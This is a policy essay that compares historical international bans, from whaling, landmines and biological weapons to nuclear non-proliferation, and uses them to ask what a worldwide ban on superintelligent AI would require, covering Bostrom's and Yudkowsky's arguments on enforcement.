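In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which governments had set up in 1946 to manage whale stocks, voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions. The decision needed only a three-quarters majority, so no single whaling country could block it.

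But a member that formally objects to one of the commission's rules does not have to follow it, as the Earth Island Institute, an environmental campaign group, explains. As with the landmine and ozone treaties, a holdout can't stop the others from going ahead, but here it can also stay in the organisation and go on hunting without breaking any rule.

Norway objected to the moratorium. The Animal Welfare Institute, another campaign group, reports that Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and sets its own quotas. Norwegian hunters landed nearly 12,000 minke whales between 1986 and 2014. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation against the moratorium. It killed 906 fin and minke whales over the same period.

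According to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*, Japan at first objected to the whaling ban and killed 5,519 whales in the 1985–86 season, then withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to bar Japanese boats from American fishing grounds. But the whaling convention lets members issue permits to kill whales for research, and Japan used them to kill 17,637 whales between 1987 and 2019. Researchers could sell the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for scientific research. Japan stopped for one season and then started a new programme.

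Japan left the commission in 2019 and openly resumed commercial whaling, but only in its own waters, and it ended its Antarctic hunts. Its 2020 quota was 383 whales, compared with an average of more than 500 a year under the research permits. The most dramatic defection from the moratorium therefore probably reduced the number of whales killed.

The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) counts more than 44,000 whales killed by the three countries from 1986 to August 2024, or about 1,150 a year. In the 1985–86 Antarctic season, Japanese and Soviet ships took 4,969 minke whales, according to the IWC's table *Total catches*. Whalers killed nearly three million large whales in the twentieth century, an average of almost 30,000 a year.

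The moratorium doesn't account for all of the difference. Whalers had already destroyed many of the stocks they depended on, and cheaper oils had replaced whale oil. The Local, a European news site, reports falling demand for whale meat in Norway and Iceland, with much of the Norwegian catch going to Japan or into animal feed. Norway at one point allowed its hunters 1,278 whales a year, but the most they had landed in any year up to 2014 was 736. If they had been able to sell more meat, the right to object would have weakened the ban much more.

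### Landmines

The countries behind the landmine treaty went ahead without the most powerful holdouts. Canada and a group of mostly smaller countries worked with campaigners to negotiate it outside the usual arms-control forums, where one government could block an agreement. The treaty forbids members to make, use, store or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, note that 122 countries signed in 1997 but that China, Russia and the United States never joined.

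For about 25 years the landmine ban worked better than might have been expected. Landmine Monitor (2025), a report by campaigners who track the treaty, found that 94 members had destroyed more than 55 million mines. Only 12 countries remained on its list of producers, and only four of those appeared to be actively making or developing mines.

The treaty also influenced the United States, which had refused to sign it. Abramson (2026) points out in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the country produced no new antipersonnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and supplied none to other countries until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. It also spent more than any other country on clearing mines.

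A few members broke the rules. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines for destroying their stocks by more than a decade, and armed groups laid mines in at least ten member countries. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about half of them in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which had joined. These mines are terrible for the people nearby, but they don't undo the benefits in countries like Mozambique, where fields have been cleared.

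The treaty works less well for a member that borders a likely enemy that hasn't joined. Russia has the largest stockpile of antipersonnel mines in the world and has used them heavily in Ukraine. In 2023, dense Russian minefields did much to stop a Ukrainian offensive. The war made mines look useful again to many European governments that had seen them as almost obsolete.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice between June and August 2025 that they would leave the treaty. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, dates the Baltic countries' exit to 27 December 2025 and expected Finland and Poland to follow on 10 January and 20 February 2026. The other members could not stop them, because the treaty requires only six months' notice and an explanation. A country at war has to stay in until the war ends, a rule meant to hold members to the ban when it mattered most. Delval and Rogers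 argue that this rule encouraged Russia's neighbours to leave while they still could.

Ukraine, already at war, announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow this. Ukraine remains legally bound, but ABC News reports that it has been using mines as well.

Finland replaced its landmines with other weapons but now wants mines as well. Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) reports that Finland finished destroying a million mines in 2015. According to Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing* (2026), it replaced them with drones, rocket launchers, modern anti-tank mines and other equipment, which its armed forces still consider vital. Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) reports that the army hopes to buy a million mines from Finnish companies for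 about €100 million, with production starting in 2028. At roughly €100 each, mines are hard to match on price. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland is also planning large-scale production.

In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also ordered a new policy that would let American forces use mines anywhere in the world. The treaty still binds 162 countries, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined.

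The treaty's record in early 2025 was a poor guide to the risk of withdrawals. Its members had spent a combined total of about 3,900 country-years in the treaty, and none had left. If each member had a constant chance of leaving, independent of the others, that record would be hard to reconcile with more than about one exit every eight years. Five countries then gave notice within two months because they shared a neighbour and were worried about the same war.

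### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its scientists expected others to catch up within a few years. The State Department asked a small group, including Oppenheimer, to work out how the world could prevent an arms race.

The group concluded that a simple ban backed by inspectors would fail. Uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors can serve peaceful purposes, so inspectors would have to watch a large legitimate industry and guess at its owners' intentions. The group proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous operation, from the mines to the plants that produced material for bombs. Countries could still do safer work under licence, such as making radioactive isotopes for medicine.

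International ownership would have made violations much easier to detect, and so less likely. Any national enrichment plant would have been a violation, so inspectors would not have had to judge whether its owners meant to misuse it, as they do under ordinary inspection. The group also wanted to limit the damage from a breach by spreading the authority's plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would still have theirs, and they would have perhaps a year's warning before it could build bombs.

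Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman chose to present the plan, made it stricter. When he put it to the United Nations in June 1946, he added that violators must always be punished and that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Dean Acheson, the official who had overseen the original report, thought this pointless because punishing a great power would mean war, whatever the voting rules were.

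The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. Most members of the Security Council were friendly to the United States, so Soviet leaders had reason to fear that they would lose every important vote. They also objected to foreign ownership and inspection of industry on Soviet soil.

The two governments disagreed just as sharply about the order of the steps. The American plan would have moved in stages, with the United States giving up its bombs only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to reveal its uranium deposits and stop its own programme while only the United States had the bomb. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out controls. The United States would then have disarmed with no reliable way to check that the Soviet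 Union was not building a bomb.

The United States and the Soviet Union continued their weapons programmes while they negotiated. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and in July 1946, during the talks, the United States tested two in the Pacific. On 30 December 1946, the UN commission considering the American plan approved it by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The talks dragged on for years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

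Historians disagree about whether a better offer could have succeeded. Baruch's position on the veto clearly made agreement harder, and a bolder American concession on timing might at least have tested Soviet intentions. But Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and his government treated even ordinary economic statistics as secrets. He would very likely have refused to let a foreign authority run his uranium mines. The United States Senate might also have refused to hand over the country's most powerful weapon. The veto probably mattered less than the two governments' distrust of each other, which left neither willing to accept a period of weakness.

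### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention required much less of governments than the Baruch Plan would have, and they agreed to it quickly. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for use as weapons. It opened for signature in 1972, after the United States had given up such weapons on its own, and took effect in 1975. Nearly every country has now joined.

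The Biological Weapons Convention was easy to join partly because it has no verification system. There are no routine inspections, and countries may still research germs for vaccines and other peaceful uses. The same culture and fermenter can therefore be legal or illegal depending on their intended use. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself.

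The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and greatly expanded its biological weapons programme within about two years. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that claimed to develop civilian medicines. Biopreparat and military institutes together employed tens of thousands of people, who developed weapons from anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

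An accident nearly exposed the programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The first detailed account from an insider came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the country had broken the convention.

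This case casts doubt on Joy's hope that scientists will expose violations. If 30,000 people worked on the programme and each independently had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of telling the outside world about it, the chance of exposure would have been 95%. Yet the programme stayed largely hidden for about fifteen years. The staff's decisions were far from independent, because many knew only their own part of the work and all lived in a police state that punished disclosure severely. Whistleblowing is likely to work best in open societies, where inspectors would also find it easiest to look.

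The lack of inspections may also have encouraged the cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had destroyed its biological weapons, but it had no agreed way to prove that to the Soviet Union.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It reasonably argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch a country determined to cheat, but might expose the secrets of drug companies and of US defensive research.

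The programme did not cause a pandemic, because the Soviet government did not use the weapons it made. It had no reason to start an epidemic that might come back across its own border. The world was also lucky that the Sverdlovsk leak was anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person, and not smallpox, which could have been much worse.

### What separates the bans that worked

The three more successful bans could all survive cheating. An illegal CFC factory, a Norwegian whaling ship and a Russian minefield each did limited damage, so others had time to respond or could carry on without the defector.

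These bans also covered things that most countries could replace or do without. Bans held up well where the substitutes were good, even though some people broke them. Where the substitutes were only partial, as with mines, several countries left when circumstances changed. A country with a good substitute gives up less by abstaining, so it needs less confidence that others will abstain too. The war in Ukraine made it riskier for Russia's neighbours to go without mines and reduced their confidence that Russia would show any restraint.

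The attempts to ban atomic and biological weapons came closest to needing perfect compliance, and both went badly. The Baruch Plan called for intrusive controls because even a single breach would be dangerous, but governments could not agree to them. The Biological Weapons Convention left out such controls and gained nearly universal support, but one of its founding members violated it on an enormous scale. Under the later nuclear non-proliferation system, governments avoided choosing between intrusive controls and broad support by letting a few countries keep their bombs.

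The best precedent for perfect worldwide cooperation is probably the campaign to eradicate smallpox, although it was not a ban. The campaign had to stop the disease in every country, because one remaining outbreak could have spread it again. It succeeded in 1977, during the Cold War, with help from both superpowers. But no company or army lost money or power when people stopped catching smallpox. Health workers could also recover from a failure by vaccinating people around the next outbreak, so the campaign had to reach zero cases only once. The Soviet Union, which had first proposed the campaign and cooperated fully in it, also developed smallpox as a weapon, breaking its promise not to.

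### The limits of five cases

Five cases are too few to measure how often bans succeed. If the most demanding kind of strict ban worked three times out of four, two attempts in a row would still both fail about 6% of the time. Two failures are therefore evidence against optimism, but not proof that such a ban is impossible.

These five are also famous cases, not a random sample, and others could give a different impression. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, inspectors confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. That makes verification look more promising than the biological case does, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

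The comparison also can't show which conditions the ozone treaty needed to succeed. The treaty had good substitutes, modest costs, easy monitoring, trade penalties, a generous fund and a danger that grew slowly, and it might have succeeded without one or two of these. Someone designing a new ban can't assume that copying the fund and the trade rules will produce the same result for a technology with no good substitute.

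Neither failure is a good test of a strict ban that governments adopt and enforce. The Baruch Plan shows how hard it is to reach an agreement, but it was never adopted, so it can't show whether countries would have complied. The Biological Weapons Convention shows how one powerful country behaved when nobody could inspect it, and that country might have behaved differently under serious inspection. Both dealt with weapons, and neither would have required thousands of private companies to give up a highly profitable product.

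## Can a coalition make a ban hold without everyone's consent?

If one actor could cause a catastrophe with a technology, every capable actor has to refrain from using it, but not every actor has to agree to the ban. A coalition can start without the holdouts, make joining worth more than staying out, control something the others need, or use force. Governments have tried all four against the spread of nuclear weapons, with mixed results.

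### Minimum membership

Many treaties take effect only when enough countries have joined. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others. Under a rule like this, most holdouts can't block the treaty, and countries that join early don't have to give anything up until enough others have agreed to do the same.

The rule can also enlarge the coalition. In the earlier free-rider game, each of 20 actors could give up a profit of 1 to give everyone a benefit of 0.3, and only four did so. Suppose they sign a treaty that binds nobody unless 15 join. If 15 join, each member gains 15 × 0.3 − 1 = 3.5. If one then left, the treaty would lapse and that member would gain nothing. The total gain across all 20 actors is now 75 out of a possible 100, instead of 20.

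This works only if members believe the treaty would lapse if one of them left. The other 14 would each still gain 3.2 by carrying on, so they would be tempted to lower the minimum. A member that expected them to do so would leave, because it would then get 4.2.

Setting the minimum very high gives every country a veto again. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. If each country had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 doing so would be only about 10%. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States tried in May 2026 to remove support for the treaty from a conference document, but other countries kept the wording in.

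Requiring fewer members lets a treaty take effect without everyone, but it doesn't restrain the countries that stay out. If one of them could destroy the biosphere, the coalition also needs a way to change what outsiders do.

### Trade penalties and payments

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus calculated how large a trade penalty would persuade countries to join a climate agreement. He first estimated what each country would do alone. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide and a country suffers a tenth of it, that country has reason to spend at most $2.50 to avoid emitting the tonne. Given the actual sizes of the world's economies, he found that countries acting separately would set carbon prices averaging about 12% of the price that would be best for the world.

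Members of his proposed club agree on a minimum price for emitting carbon dioxide, which each can impose through a tax or tradable permits. They also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make staying out expensive, so it doesn't depend on how much carbon dioxide was emitted in making a product.

In one example, the agreed price is $25 a tonne, the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow.

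| Tariff on non-members | US gain if it joins ($ billion a year) | US gain if it stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff on nonmembers, the United States does better by staying out of the coalition and letting others cut emissions. With a tariff, selling abroad costs it more if it stays out, and if it joins, it profits from taxing the remaining outsiders. That profit disappears once every country has joined, but a country that then left would face tariffs from all the others.

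Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined without a tariff. At agreed prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 2–3% brought in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff secured more than 90% of the possible gain. Without penalties, a coalition that began with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, collapsed every time.

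The club stopped working well at a carbon price of $100 a tonne. Even a 10% tariff didn't get every region to join, and at medium tariffs the average carbon price was lower than when the club required only $50. Most regions preferred to pay the tariff, which left the club too small for its tariffs to hurt them much. If every region had joined, emissions would have fallen by 18% at $25 and by 72% at $100. In the simplified model, costs rise with the square of the cut, so members' costs are about 16 times as high at $100 as at $25, while the tariff on outsiders stays the same.

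A ban on a profitable technology has the same weakness, except that a country would weigh the tariff against lost profit instead of the cost of cutting emissions. Suppose a tariff would cost a country $10 billion a year. It might give up a technology worth $5 billion a year to avoid the tariff, but not one worth $100 billion. The coalition could cut off all trade, as the ozone treaty did for the chemicals it covered, but a total embargo on a large economy would also be very expensive for the countries imposing it.

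Nordhaus assumes that countries change trade law to allow the tariffs and that outsiders don't retaliate. He warns that the scheme could endanger the open trading system, and offers it as an illustration, not a finished proposal. He also leaves out any threshold beyond which damage becomes catastrophic. In his model, with an agreed price of $50 and a 6% tariff, two of the 15 regions stayed out and the world still gained $228 billion a year. That would be a great success for climate change, but if the danger were a self-replicating device, having two regions outside the agreement could be fatal.

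Payments can bring in countries that tariffs would not, but their total cost grows with each country that accepts, whereas nobody pays the tariffs if every country joins. Payments also depend on trust. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia in return for reactor fuel, aid and assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. A country considering a similar offer now has reason to ask whether the promises will be kept once it has nothing left to bargain with.

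### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a scarce input, such as a rare material, whose few suppliers a coalition can control. It lets a ban depend on those suppliers instead of on everyone who might use the input. Suppose 100 actors would build a device if they could get a certain component, and only three companies make it. If the ban depends on the 100 users, and each has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is about 0.6%. If it depends on the three suppliers, each with the same 95% chance, the chance that all of them comply is about 86%.

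The suppliers must give up sales, however, and the buyers have a strong reason to make the component themselves or find a way to do without it. A coalition that uses a chokepoint therefore helps create competitors to its own suppliers. Controls on new supplies also do nothing about stocks that people already have. Most proposals to ban superintelligent AI use advanced computer chips as the chokepoint, but governments have tested this approach for much longer with nuclear material.

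A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which reactors produce, or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use fuel with 3–5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. The coalition can therefore concentrate on monitoring enrichment plants and the plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, rather than every physicist.

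### The non-proliferation system

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, and the treaty let them keep those weapons if they promised to work towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return could receive help with nuclear power, medicine and research. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) gives a total of 191 members.

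The bargain made membership attractive, but it also spread some of the skills and equipment needed for a bomb. Most of the work of enrichment comes early, when there is the most unwanted material to remove. Enriching uranium to 4.5%, a normal level for reactor fuel, takes about three quarters of the work needed to reach weapons-grade 90%. At 60%, about 99% of the work is done. So a country can follow the rules for years and then need only a short time to make material for a bomb.

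Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) try to detect that last step. They check each country's records against the material itself, install cameras and seals, and take samples. They can give other governments time to react, but they can't physically stop anyone. At first they mainly checked the sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while it was a member in good standing. The agency then drew up stronger rules that let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice, but each country decides whether to accept them.

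Suppliers also agreed to control exports. In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of nuclear material and equipment. These restrictions didn't stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had taken enrichment designs from his job in the Netherlands in the 1970s. His network later sold equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

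Four countries outside the original five now have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they didn't violate it by building them. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. South Africa, by contrast, dismantled six bombs and then joined in 1991.

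Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The treaty only partly explains this. American protection also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb, and others found one too expensive. Still, incentives, inspections and scarce materials have together held back most of the countries that could have built one.

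The system has therefore worked fairly well as a strategy that needs most countries to cooperate, but not all. It has survived the arrival of four new nuclear powers, none of which has used its weapons in war. If it had needed every country to forgo nuclear weapons, it would have failed almost at once, since five already had them when it began. Letting those five keep their weapons made the treaty possible, but it also left the world exposed to a large nuclear war.

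#### The system in 2026

That compromise is now under severe strain. Members review the treaty every five years or so, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time running. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the United States demanded that the text say Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that Russia, China and Iran then blocked an agreement on improving the review process itself.

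These meetings work by consensus, so a few countries can block a statement that all the others support, but the treaty stays in force without one. The five recognised nuclear powers also worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their own arsenals. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) concludes that countries still strongly support the treaty in words but have done little to follow through. Other countries have less reason to keep their side of the bargain the more the nuclear powers neglect theirs.

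The dispute over Iran is more urgent. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in February 2026. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the first attacks wrecked much of the nuclear programme, and that inspectors have been unable to visit the bombed sites since. They also can't verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which they should normally check every month. That stockpile contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so Iran may have the material for ten.

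Inspectors also don't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they had planned to visit on the day the bombing began. Iran denies wanting a bomb and says it will restore full inspections when conditions allow, but not while the United States is threatening further attacks.

Iran is now openly considering leaving the treaty. China's state news agency, Xinhua (2026), reported that the IAEA voted on 9 September to refer Iran's alleged violations to the UN Security Council. It also reported that Iran's Assembly of Experts, a senior clerical body, called on the authorities on 12 November to consider withdrawing. By 23 November, according to the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), the Iranian parliament was ready to pass the law needed to withdraw as soon as the country's leaders decided to do so. Iran would then be leaving as North Korea did,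 although leaving would not by itself show that it was building a bomb.

### Pre-emptive force

In his 2002 article, Bostrom argued that countries should be prepared to use force against a holdout as a last resort. In his nanotechnology scenario, a device that could destroy the biosphere is easier to build than a defence against it. Responsible countries agree to limits and monitoring, but one refuses. He argued that the others should first try persuasion and pressure, then threaten force, and use it if necessary.

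He accepted that attacking a sovereign country is normally wrong. But he argued that developing such a device without adequate controls would itself be an act of aggression, because it would endanger everyone more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He thought the attackers should do no more than is needed to reduce the danger to an acceptable level, and might owe compensation to people who had little say in what their government did. He also wanted democracies to discuss such an attack in advance, because they rarely act until a danger has been demonstrated, and here the first demonstration could end humanity.

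The argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Let a be the chance that the holdout causes it if left alone, s the share of that risk that an attack would remove, and w the chance that the attack starts an equally terrible war. Roughly, attacking lowers the total risk only if

a × s > w

If a is 50%, s is 80% and w is 5%, an attack removes 40 percentage points of risk and adds 5. If a is only 5% and s is 50%, it removes 2.5 points and still adds 5. Bostrom had something like the first case in mind, since he specified that doing nothing would very likely lead to catastrophe. Governments will seldom have such clear evidence about a technology that nobody has built.

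They may also misjudge the evidence they have. One government can launch a pre-emptive attack alone, so the unilateralist's curse applies to such attacks as much as to the technology. If five powers could each attack, and each had a 16% chance of wrongly deciding that it should, there would be a 58% chance of at least one making that mistake. Requiring all five to agree would reduce mistaken attacks, but would let any one of them block a necessary attack.

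Attacks on nuclear sites have had very different results. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret programme. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. In Iran, bombing wrecked equipment that would take years to replace, but other governments now know less about its uranium. If one hidden laboratory could defeat a ban, losing such knowledge could outweigh the damage to known sites.

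Force is also least useful against the strongest holdouts. No coalition could safely bomb the laboratories of a country that can destroy the coalition's cities in return. The threat of attack therefore gives weaker countries another reason to get nuclear weapons before they refuse a ban.

### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom made a more general case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a drawn ball back. Humanity has not yet drawn a black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

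In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Physicists could have kept the secret for a while, but others would have rediscovered it. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass and metal in the world, and the bomb would have needed no scarce material that they could control instead. A few violent people would have been enough to destroy many cities.

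Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He says the present system has three features. States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it.

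He proposes preventive policing to remedy the first weakness. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from causing mass destruction. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people, and at least eight would remain even if police stopped 99.9% of them. At the extreme, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while computers scan for suspicious activity and alert human officers. He estimates that this system would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year.

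Such a system would still fail if one country stayed outside it. In one of Bostrom's examples, a single malicious use of biotechnology could start a pandemic that kills billions. If a country of ten million people refused to monitor its citizens, it might contain ten people willing to start one. The country might be peaceful and well run, and might have refused to protect privacy. Bostrom argues that the rest of the world still could not accept the refusal, just as it objects to a failed state that shelters pirates.

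Preventive policing therefore needs every country to agree to take part, unless somebody can compel the last one. That is why Bostrom also calls for stronger global governance. As far as this argument goes, a superpower dominant enough to impose controls in an emergency could provide that governance in place of a world government that everyone had chosen.

He thinks governments may have to build these powers before they need them, because negotiations can take decades and someone might publish a dangerous discovery tomorrow. He warns against relying on fear to produce agreement in time, citing the Cold War, when both superpowers understood the danger of nuclear war and still kept most of their weapons.

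These claims depend on the hypothesis being true. Bostrom regards that as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that if it is true, the world needs much stronger policing and governance to be safe in general. The more likely the hypothesis is, the stronger the reason to favour such powers. He doesn't conclude that people should create these powers, because his article leaves out most of the arguments against doing so.

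### Abuse, permanent tyranny and total risk

The obvious objection is that rulers would abuse such power, for example by using the system to find people organising protests as well as people building weapons. Bostrom acknowledges this and suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system, and showing each official only the information needed for a particular decision. These safeguards would make casual abuse harder, but they would do much less to stop a government that controlled all the supposedly independent bodies.

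Ordinary tyrannies end when their subjects rebel, their rulers fall out, or other countries defeat them. A world government with near-perfect surveillance could prevent rebellion and would have no foreign enemies. If the wrong people captured it, they might keep it forever, which would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived.

Bostrom replies that a careful project started in calm times might make tyranny less likely, because it could keep frightened people from building a worse project in a crisis. He adds that some extra risk of tyranny could be worth accepting if the protection were good enough. Governments could also build the system and leave most of it switched off, but a future ruler could still seize it.

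As with a permanent ban, even a small yearly risk adds up. A 0.1% yearly chance of a takeover would become a 63% chance over a thousand years. Creating a powerful authority to enforce a ban therefore transfers part of the problem to the authority. Such an authority would be easier to justify for a few decades, while people developed a defence, but those in charge would then have to give up their power on time.

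A world authority might also increase the danger from technology. Bostrom suggests that it could keep some nuclear weapons in case a country tried to build its own. It would need advanced AI to watch everyone, and might develop other weapons to stay ahead of rebels. The Soviet Union had one of the most intrusive police systems in history and used its control to hide an enormous biological weapons programme, so watching citizens offers no protection when the government breaks the rules. Bostrom notes that such surveillance may do little to prevent conflicts between states, and could make them worse.

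The authority could also block useful research, either by mistake or because new industries threatened its supporters. Faster progress might produce vaccines and other defences in time to make so much policing unnecessary. This is less likely if a weapon is much easier to develop than a defence against it, as Bostrom expected with destructive nanobots.

Nobody knows the numbers that determine whether the authority would raise or lower the total risk. Suppose the chance of a technological catastrophe is 10% and the authority would remove four fifths of that risk. It would lower the total risk if it added less than 8 percentage points through tyranny or its own weapons. If the original chance were 2%, it would have to add less than 1.6 points. So people who agree about how dangerous governments are can still disagree about the proposal, because they differ on how likely a technological catastrophe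 is.

More limited measures avoid much of this problem. Bostrom suggests background checks for some laboratory staff, and letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone who wants one. These measures would protect against only some of the dangers, as he points out, but they would require far less power over ordinary people.

### When a few powerful actors are enough

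A ban doesn't need everyone's agreement if a small group can prevent everyone else from breaking it. The group must control something that every builder needs and can't easily replace, or be strong enough to make every holdout stop. It must discover violations early enough to act before they cause serious harm, so building the technology has to be slow or conspicuous. Its members must also follow the ban themselves, unless exempting them wouldn't defeat its purpose.

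The last condition most distinguishes nuclear weapons from a technology that could destroy the world by accident. The non-proliferation system could let five countries keep their bombs because a country can own a bomb without using it. If an experiment could escape and multiply, letting the five most powerful countries continue would leave five possible sources of disaster. Those countries would have to restrain one another, and no outside power could force them to.

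The group also has to stay small. The first American plants for enriching uranium were among the largest buildings in the world and used enormous amounts of electricity. Later centrifuge plants needed only a few per cent as much power and were much smaller, which made them easier to hide. Once Khan's network was selling the designs, a country no longer had to invent the technology or buy it from a member of the suppliers' group.

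If the three suppliers in the earlier example became ten, the chance that all of them complied would fall from 86% to 60%. The coalition can try to respond by controlling a different input, such as special metals or precision machine tools, but each new control affects more legitimate businesses. If builders eventually need only ordinary materials and published instructions, the coalition can control only people's behaviour, which it can monitor only in countries that allow monitoring or that it can force to comply.

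## What would a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI require?

Training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. A ban on superintelligence could therefore target the chip supply, a kind of chokepoint that Bostrom did not expect nanotechnology to have. The ban would also have to cover research, which is much easier to hide, and restrain the United States and China, which nobody else could force to comply.

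### How Yudkowsky came to support a halt

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky called unanimous strategies unworkable and hoped that one group would build a Friendly AI first. By November 2021 he had lost hope in that plan, but he still saw no point in a ban. He said in an online discussion that the main obstacle was the technical problem of making AI safe. Even if several major governments held back, he said, somebody else would build a lethal AI within three months or two years, unless those governments were willing to start nuclear wars to prevent it. When his questioner replied that this sounded like a failure of coordination, Yudkowsky answered that no realistic amount of coordination would be enough.

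In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down large computer clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and lower the limit on computing power for training as methods improved. They would also have to be willing to bomb data centres used to break the rules. He argued that learning to build superintelligence safely could take thirty years or more, and that humanity would not get a second try. He took some hope from people outside the industry, who often said, when told of the danger, that perhaps nobody should build such a thing.

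Yudkowsky seems to have changed his mind more about the alternatives to a ban than about how difficult a ban would be. Once he expected the local project to fail, even a small chance of a successful ban looked better. His proposal also didn't need every country's consent, because the countries enforcing it would use force against any that refused.

### The draft treaty

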